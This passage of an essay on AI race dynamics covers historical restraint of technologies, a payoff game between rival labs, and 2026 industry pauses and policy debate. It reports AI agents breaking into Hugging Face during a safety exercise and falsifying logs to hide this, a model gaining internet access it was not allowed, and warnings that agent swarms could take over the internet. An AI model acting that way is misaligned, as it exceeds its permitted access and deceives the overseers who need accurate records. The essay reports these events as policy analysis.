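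AI Impacts, the research group whose website carries Grace's essay, thinks the biggest reason to doubt its own examples is that it's unclear whether anyone would have profited from the technologies. Societies can forgo enormous benefits when nobody in particular would make money from them. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight could reduce global warming, and AI Impacts puts the benefits at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at a thousandth of that. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented even most of the research, but no company could have charged the world for a cooler climate. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines might have brought the vaccines into use more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, yet it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more.

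Another objection is that restraint usually only delays a technology. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. Japan had few foreign rivals during that time, and it started buying modern weapons soon after Western warships forced it to open its ports. Someone who believes in competition between societies would predict this. AI Impacts accepts that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and that there is much less for pauses of around a thousand years.

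But fifty years is a long time for people alive now. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023), one of Mechanize's founders, gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would legally delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He thought they might ban it outright, keep extending a temporary pause as Germany had done with nuclear power, or make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. His later essay also allows for delay, so the two are consistent, but a possible delay of a decade or more makes "already written" sound like an overstatement.

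People also forget technologies that nobody built, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. Maas points out that the public remembers failures of arms control much better than abandoned projects. Few people know that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up work on "death dust", a radioactive weapon, or that the physicist Edward Teller had plans for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. People who do hear of such a project tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas therefore believes that his survey may underestimate how common restraint is. He may be right, but many forgotten projects were probably just bad ideas. Teller's bomb, for example, was far more powerful than any obvious target required.

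### How AI compares

AI's value to its developers is closer to that of nuclear weapons than to that of most technologies societies have restrained. Frontier companies can charge for their models, whereas no one could profit from cooling the planet. Maas noted that governments and companies found it easiest to abandon projects that required years of work before they yielded anything useful, but AI companies can sell each model while they develop the next. In 2022, Maas also listed public aversion among the factors that had helped restrain past technologies but seemed weak or absent for AI. But most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

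The number of developers is more favourable to restraint. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett of Mechanize) examined what governments would need to restrain AI. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he notes that a few factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, and that relatively few researchers can advance the technology. By contrast, anyone with a computer could copy encryption software in the 1990s. In *Can the world really control AI before it's too late?*, Oh sees it as a difficulty that private companies develop most AI, whereas governments develop nuclear weapons. But a government usually has more power over a company within its borders than over a foreign state.

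A violation would be easier to detect while a model is being trained than after it is finished. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and a building that holds so many is hard to hide. Inspectors would still need some way to monitor the chips, because a data centre training a powerful model can look much like one updating a search engine. Once trained, a model can run on a few chips, and the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Finished models are therefore more like germ weapons than nuclear ones in that governments could not be sure a rival had deleted every copy.

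Training may also become easier to hide. Peter Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take only about 400 in five years (100,000 ÷ 3⁵). Nothing similar has happened to uranium enrichment. AI Impacts expects such improvements to slow dramatically under a long ban, because investors and researchers would move to other fields. That is plausible, but governments would have to discourage the research as well as count the chips.

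AI has partial substitutes. People can still do the office work that agents do, though at a higher price, and narrow, specialised programs can help find new drugs. But these substitutes would not reassure a government that expects its rival to build a superintelligence. Governments dealt with a similar fear over nuclear weapons by promising to protect their allies, and they persuaded reluctant countries to phase out CFCs partly by paying them. Hatz describes a 2024 proposal called "Chips for Peace" that would apply the same approach to AI. Member countries would regulate their most advanced systems, share the benefits widely and restrict the supply of essential inputs to countries that refused to join. Nobody knows whether a country that could hope to have all the benefits would accept a share of them.

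Restraint might also have to work better for AI than it has for any earlier technology. With most earlier technologies, the danger grew with the quantity. Someone who worries about nuclear waste, for example, will consider two power stations about twice as bad as one. AI Impacts warns that a single AI system might be powerful enough to endanger the whole world. If so, it would be a disaster to limit AI only as well as nuclear weapons, which spread from four states to nine in six decades. But people who want to slow AI down only until researchers know how to make it safe do not need a sixty-year ban.

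## Can rival companies and governments slow down?

Even a short slowdown can put whoever goes first at a disadvantage. A company that delays its next model may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind another country. Executives and officials who say they have no choice but to race usually have this risk in mind. They could be right even if they would all prefer a slower pace.

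### A game with two companies

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies must each decide whether to race or slow down for safety. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, they spend more on chips and salaries but end up level, and each gets 2. If only one races, it takes much of the market and gets 4, while the other gets 1.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other company does. A company that races gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival paces, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone doesn't solve it.

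This version leaves out any danger from AI itself. Suppose racing makes a serious accident more likely, and the accident would hurt both companies, whichever caused it. Each company then loses an expected 1.5 if only one races and 2 if both do.

| What one company gets | If the other paces | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| No danger: pace | 3 | 1 |
| No danger: race | 4 | 2 |
| With danger: pace | 3 | −0.5 |
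| With danger: race | 2.5 | 0 |

Once the companies take the danger into account, pacing together is stable, because a company that raced alone would get 2.5 instead of 3. But racing together is stable too, because a company that slowed down alone would get −0.5 instead of 0. With these numbers, each company should pace if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pace too.

Both companies also have to believe in the danger. If an executive puts the expected harm from one company racing alone at only 0.5, racing alone still looks better than pacing, with a payoff of 3.5 instead of 3. That executive is back in the prisoner's dilemma, and so is any competitor.

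Inspection can help even companies that care nothing about safety. Suppose there is no danger, but each company promises to pace for as long as the other does. An inspector might catch a cheat early enough for the other company to start racing too. Cheating then brings 4 if the inspector misses it and 2 if not. If *q* is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating is worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than the 3 from keeping the promise once *q* is above one half. The inspector can therefore miss some cheating, but has to catch it early enough more than half the time.

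In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race among several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, but the less care the winner takes, the more likely a disaster becomes. The researchers found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can greater enmity, meaning how much each team would hate to see another win. This is especially true when cutting corners affects who wins more than skill does.

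They also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. If a team knows exactly how far behind it is, it also knows how much care it would have to give up to get ahead. This result concerns knowledge of capabilities, so it is not an argument against having inspectors check precautions. The model assumes that the first team to finish gains an enormous advantage. If several companies can go on sharing the market, as they do now, each has less reason to take such risks.

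Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race helps to create one. In the game with danger, a politician who insists that the other side will never slow down gives listeners a reason to race. People on the other side hear this too, and may conclude that the politician intends to race whatever they do.

### From the pause letter to the first pauses

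In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed it. The letter did not stop training, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

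The prisoner's dilemma predicts this outcome, but the letter wasn't a strong test of it. The letter gave companies no way to check on one another, and Amodei, for one, thinks a pause would have been premature.

By July 2026, many people inside the companies wanted at least to be able to slow down. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz, reprints a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories work under the pressure they describe, so their letter is good evidence that the pressure is real.

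That month OpenAI also disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nearly 700 agents took part in the break-in during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought companies still had not introduced serious controls to prevent such incidents.

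OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to its November document *Managing frontier AI risk*. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that during the pause OpenAI also halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI later wrote that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)).

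These pauses show that a leading company can stop even if its rivals don't. OpenAI halted its most important training for eleven days while Anthropic and Google were free to continue. But it was partly dealing with its own security failure. It has not shown that it would stop for a danger that hasn't yet caused an incident, or stay stopped for months while a rival overtook it.

### Amodei's three steps

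Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He treated the Hugging Face break-in as a warning to the whole industry. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents that was just as out of control might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He did not want companies to stop training models, but he thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research.

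First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training methods and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons, probably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Last, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei did not insist on this order, but the evaluators matter most because they play the part of the inspector in the game.

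Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk replied "Dario is right" but, as Outlook India pointed out, did not commit xAI to anything. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But Outlook India reported that Google DeepMind was not endorsing a slowdown as a company, so Hassabis may have spoken only for himself.

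Dave Karpf, who objects to the industry designing its own rules, thinks the evaluators would soon lose their independence. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors stationed in some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he argues, evaluators would work beside Anthropic's staff, probably for a fraction of the pay, and would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in scandal. He also thinks the plan suits Anthropic, since the government would make competitors adopt practices that Anthropic already has.

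Karpf is right that voluntary inspection is weak, because a company can end it when the findings become inconvenient. But evaluators have already published at least one finding that was awkward for Anthropic. Weeks before Amodei's second essay on pacing, the non-profit METR reviewed the company's internal data at its invitation and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei had also called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and in November he included this requirement in his proposals for a law. Karpf's objection therefore applies mainly to the period before such a law exists, but AI is advancing so quickly that this period may be the one that matters.

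### Suspicions about motives

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, again accused Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals. He said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked and told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He also suspected they were worried about lawsuits, because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

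Sacks is right that nobody needs permission for a short pause, as OpenAI showed. But a company that slows down alone falls behind without stopping anybody else. Fudan University in Shanghai published a summary of a report proposing that well-resourced laboratories in several countries pause together, under the same conditions and with verification, because one laboratory acting alone would achieve much less.

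His point about lawsuits supports pacing more than he may have intended, because fear of being sued would make companies more careful. In the game without danger, if a company expects to pay more than 1 for the harm its racing causes, racing brings it less than 3 against a rival that paces and less than 1 against a rival that races. It then does better by pacing in either case, even if it doesn't trust its rival.

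Liability works only if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay, and neither is likely in a catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei opposed any weakening of liability and wrote that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this and on the point that liability is not enough on its own. Amodei's position is hard to reconcile with the theory that he wants regulation as protection from lawsuits, but it is not evidence either way on whether he wants it as a barrier to competitors.

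Anthropic describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it pushes competitors to be careful by showing that careful development can succeed commercially. Mowshowitz argues that this strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, which also pushes its competitors to go faster. Both effects are plausible. Altman's promise to admit evaluators is an example of the first, but nobody can observe how fast OpenAI would have moved without competition from Anthropic.

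One way to judge whether a company means what it says is to see whether it accepts a disadvantage that its competitors don't share. Karpf noted in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and accepted a disadvantage of this kind eleven days later.

### How much time a delay buys

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Amodei said that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

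Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any company that slows down. They may have been reacting to something else, and one day's trading is a poor guide to what they would do if the company lost its lead.

Anthropic also promised that after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days. These waits are meant to slow the loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next.

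Forecasters have estimated how long these measures would delay AI development. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, released its estimate the next day in Lifland's (2026) post *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) then used the project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

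| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |
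| 60-day wait for each new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence: 126 days |

Six weeks without pretraining causes such a short delay mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Similarly, the waiting periods lose much of their effect because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers keep working with the best model they are already using, which is only slightly behind the new one. None of these measures would provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, even if every company adopted the 60-day wait.

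The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same model, so one does not confirm the other. Lifland describes the figures for waiting periods as medians of very wide ranges, and thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were five times as high, Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by about two weeks at most. Amodei may still be right that six weeks is a long time for his company, since a company can lose a good part of its lead through a delay that makes little difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

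Häggström (2026) harshly criticizes the 14-day wait in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In September he had compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He thought the driver needed to stop, and he understood Amodei to be proposing a reduction to 50. After reading the November essay, he changed his estimate of Amodei's proposed speed from 50 to 85.

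Lifland is less dismissive. He thinks the 14-day wait is worth having, partly because it would give companies practice at holding back, but he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible. He and Amodei disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects this would take many years of slower progress. Neither can prove his estimate, because nobody has yet shown how to make a superintelligence safe. The announcement shows that a company can delay a major training run without an accident to prompt it, which OpenAI's pauses had not established.

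### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even an AI that shared their goals if they could no longer understand it. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up control of humanity's future.

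*OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that the proposed common standards were meant to let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals. In the game, such standards would move both companies from racing to pacing at the same time, so neither would have to risk slowing down alone.

A common limit on AI development requires a shared way to measure progress. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model always gave the correct next word a one-in-four chance, its perplexity would be 4, and a better model would score lower. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had called on 22 November for shared measures of progress, acknowledged that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't capture the improvement that comes from letting a model reason step by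 step. OpenAI published its own scores but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them (InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026)).

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's scores too and offered to work with OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he argued that companies could easily game the measure and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious problem because a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its agents much more capable.

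The exchange is still a small advance on 2023, because two direct rivals are now publishing commercially sensitive figures and arguing about how to set a limit. But Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that publishing scores could encourage racing if the companies never agree on the limit, because each would know how close the other is. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limit and what part governments would play.

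### Washington and Beijing

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters on a trip to Ireland, and he called the industry's fears "a hoax" during a live phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He estimated that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, and perhaps a year and a half.

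If Trump is right that the danger is a hoax, his policy of racing is the better choice whatever China does. More trust in Beijing would not change his mind, but evidence of danger might. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different reason, arguing that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium. That objection applies to the United States stopping alone and has less force if China stops too.

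Chinese state media were also hostile. The *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused him of trying to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from global decisions about AI (NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). The phrase "Cold War playbook" came from the newspaper's editorial, although Alberto attributed it to Xi. Xi said at the White House that AI should always remain under human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

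The hostility arose because Amodei's essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Three months earlier, Science and Technology Daily had attacked Anthropic for advising Washington to slow China down, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Chinese readers therefore had reason to suspect that "pacing" meant China would be the one to slow down.

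*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* report, quotes telecoms analyst Ma Jihua as predicting that "no company will actually slow down." Four days later, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Ma's other claim, that the leaders in a race want everyone else to slow down, is harder to dismiss. The report also includes a milder statement from Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry, who warned against fear-mongering and confrontation and called on all countries to develop AI together. Guo did not offer a joint slowdown or rule one out.

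Amodei has a reason for combining a slowdown with export controls. The lead American companies have over Chinese companies limits how much time they can gain by slowing down before they are caught. If the lead is twelve months and American companies start working at half speed, while Chinese companies continue at the old American speed, the gap shrinks by half a month every month and closes after two years. By then the American companies have made one year's progress in two years, so they have gained twelve months. At a quarter of the old speed, the gap would close after sixteen months, and they would again have gained twelve.

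Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he wants would use up that lead and probably more. The lead would last longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models, because they would then slow down too. But if Lifland is right that safety will take many years, the lead is much too short and the United States will probably need an agreement with China.

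Export controls could lengthen the lead, but they also make an agreement harder to reach because they give Chinese officials evidence that the United States wants to win. Americans who hear that China will never cooperate then become more determined to keep the controls. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about this process, but the rivalry would continue even if politicians stopped calling it a race, because both countries want the military and economic advantages of AI.

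Engineers in both countries feel the same pressure. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes low-level code that makes AI models run efficiently, and he expects AI to match him at it within a year. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he reasoned that even if he delayed his company's work, other companies' models would end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote. He added that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to give everyone cheap access to the most advanced AI.

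The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July, calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research together for a couple of years, with measures to stop either from cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. Lifland suggests the United States should pause first, to show China it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Like the conditional promise in the game, this approach would fail if neither country could tell in time whether the other was cheating.

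So far the two governments have agreed on much less. At their September summit, Trump and Xi decided to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and scheduled further talks for November. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that this may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. His judgement fits the events of 2026, but those events don't show that an agreement to slow down is impossible. The two leaders did not want a slowdown that year, and their governments have not yet tried to negotiate one.

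Even the incident channel will take work. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share, such as an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. These reports would not slow anyone down, but after a few years of receiving accurate ones, officials would have some evidence of whether the other side could keep a larger promise.

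## Do stories about AI change what happens?

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that talk of an AI race helps to create one. This is one case of a broader claim that when enough people believe something is inevitable, their belief helps to bring it about. Many critics of the AI industry take the broader claim for granted. Rehak, for example, writes that narratives about AI will eventually have material consequences for politics and society at large. If these critics are right, people who call AI unstoppable are helping to make it so. Otherwise, campaigners who fight over wording could spend their time better.

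### Prophecies and schedules

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. His example was a run on a sound bank. Such a bank might owe 100 depositors $1,000 each, keep $20,000 in cash and lend the rest to reliable borrowers. On an ordinary day it can pay everyone who asks. But if a rumour that it is failing leads 21 depositors to withdraw all their money at once, it can't pay the last of them. Those who came early acted sensibly, given what the others were doing, and they will remember the rumour as correct.

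By this definition, a forecast that comes true is not self-fulfilling if the event would have happened anyway. Mechanize's founders could accept Merton's whole argument and still say they are only describing AI correctly. Forecasts can also prevent the events they predict. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons may have helped persuade governments to limit it, and Yudkowsky clearly hopes his warnings will turn out wrong for the same reason.

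Donald MacKenzie, a scholar of technology, studied a related effect in finance. In 1973 three economists published a formula for the price of an option, which is a right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price. At first, prices on the new options exchange in Chicago did not fit the formula very well. Traders then began to carry sheets of prices calculated from it, and they bought options that looked cheap and sold ones that looked expensive, which moved market prices towards the formula. MacKenzie calls this performativity, meaning that people make a theory more accurate by using it. This can happen without anyone being mistaken. After the crash of 1987, prices moved away from the formula again.

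Moore's law is the best-known case in technology. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He predicted that it would keep doubling for ten years, to about 65,000. In 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years. No law of nature requires this pace. A chip factory needs lenses, chemicals, measuring instruments and design software from many suppliers, and a supplier that is ready two years before the others has nobody to sell to. From the 1990s the industry therefore published roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would need and when. Firms used the forecast as a schedule and roughly kept to it for decades, because they expected rivals to overtake them if they planned for a slower pace and could not get the equipment for a faster one.

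They could do so only while the schedule was physically possible. In the mid-2000s chips began to overheat, and their clock speeds almost stopped rising, although every manufacturer wanted faster chips. Intel later brought out one generation of chips years late. Nobody can say how fast chips would have improved without the roadmaps, either, because there was no second chip industry to compare with. The case makes it plausible that a shared expectation can affect when a technology arrives, which is a weaker claim than that it decides whether the technology arrives.

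Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* is somewhat similar. According to *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), the essay's language of "compounding" progress gives readers a sense that AI has its own momentum. But suppliers can't work out from that what to build or by what date.

### From message to outcome

A story about AI can change events only if people hear it, come to believe it, and act differently as a result, and if those actions make a difference. The effect usually shrinks at each step. If a message persuades 10% of its readers, and 10% of those act on it, only 1% of its readers have acted.

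The same belief can also lead people to do opposite things. An investor who thinks AI is inevitable may buy shares before the price goes up. A truck driver may decide there is no point in writing to his senator, while an official with the same belief may start planning for unemployment. This belief could therefore speed AI up, weaken opposition to it and improve preparations for it at the same time. Its overall effect depends heavily on who holds it, since one chief executive can have more influence over AI than a great many voters.

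### What senators heard

Lawmakers are few but influential, so a story that persuaded them could matter a great deal. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, where 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. She selected statements from the hearings, grouped them by theme, and found three assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values.

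William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone can obtain the algorithms and send software around the world. Altman did not call AI inevitable, but Leach thinks he assumed it was. Altman described two options for OpenAI, both of which involved building the technology. The company could give society time to get used to it, or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once.

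Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers. Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to rule out legislation that would slow or meaningfully shape AI.

Blumenthal's words support a narrower claim, that companies would not pause. The reason he gave, a lack of rules, is an argument for making some. Despite this prediction, he and a Republican colleague, Josh Hawley, proposed in September 2023 that companies should need a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. Still, his prediction is somewhat like the rumour about the bank, because the chair of a Senate subcommittee on technology has some influence over whether a pause happens.

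It is also hard to tell who influenced whom, because a transcript can't show what a senator believed before the hearing. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, before Dally used the image at the third. Leach has better evidence that senators repeated the industry's claims about benefits. At the first hearing, Altman said he hoped OpenAI's tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. But senators did not hear only from people who thought slowing down was impossible, since two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

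Leach notes that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable and also warned that strict regulation would stifle it. Both claims can be true if regulation would stop development in the United States but not in China. But then their argument depends on what China would do, and senators could have questioned them about that.

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators in late 2021. They randomly assigned each legislator to receive a story about AI, expert information, or only a description of the think tank. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match. Compared with the description alone, stories increased engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%.

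*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment that measured legislators' engagement by whether they clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. Stories about ethics and society attracted as much interest as stories about economic competition. The experiment is good evidence that a story can get a legislator's attention about as well as a fact sheet can. It did not measure whether anyone changed their mind or their vote.

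### Is every camp fatalistic?

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that people who disagree about almost everything else in AI share a belief that its path is set. The paper compares one text from each of three camps. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, represents those who warn of extinction. The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The third text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers study the harm AI does to marginalised people.

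They asked what future each text describes, who would gain or lose in it, what role the text gives science, and how much room it leaves for human choice. In their reading, MIRI expects catastrophe and DAIR expects deepening inequality unless people do what each recommends, while Andreessen expects abundance if people do what he recommends.

An engineer who warns that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it is not being fatalistic, because she thinks a repair could prevent it. Similarly, MIRI wants governments to agree on a way to halt AI development, which would be pointless if nothing could stop it. This makes Oldenburg and Papyshev's description of MIRI's account as "explicitly fatalistic" unconvincing.

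The charge fits Andreessen better. He explicitly rejects technological determinism, yet he treats the benefits of technology and free markets as nearly automatic and dismisses most worries about them. But he also regards regulation and stagnation as enemies, which he would have no reason to fear if progress were guaranteed.

The charge is least fair to DAIR, which holds that researchers can refuse to build a harmful system even when they know how. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that such critics tend to suggest that regulation is futile, but also credit their school of thought with informing the European Union's AI Act. If these critics informed the Act, they probably did not think regulation was futile.

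A narrower version of their criticism is more convincing. Each camp tends to present its own remedy as the only one, so a reader who finds that remedy unrealistic may conclude that nothing can be done. For instance, someone who thinks a worldwide halt is impossible could overlook smaller measures that might reduce the danger.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in the policies of several governments, but they define it very broadly. They count the EU's risk categories, for example, because these are based on the assumption that officials can identify risks in advance, as is nearly every safety law. They admit that they don't know how such ideas reach policymakers. They cite a more telling study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that official documents in China, the United States, France and Germany all described AI as inevitable and disruptive. The four governments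 used this to argue for state leadership and investment, so officials, at least, seem to treat inevitability as a reason to act.

### Does wording matter, or only content?

Leo Marx and Grigera objected to sentences that make a technology the subject and leave out the people who decide. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied the related habit of describing AI as if it were a person. They gave US adults seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems companies use to recommend films and products. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

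The analysis included 815 participants, who answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers compared the two wordings on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence on 12 measures favoured the conclusion that wording made no difference, and the last was inconclusive. This counts against the idea that one article with misleading grammar noticeably changes its readers' opinions, but it does not rule out an effect from years of repetition.

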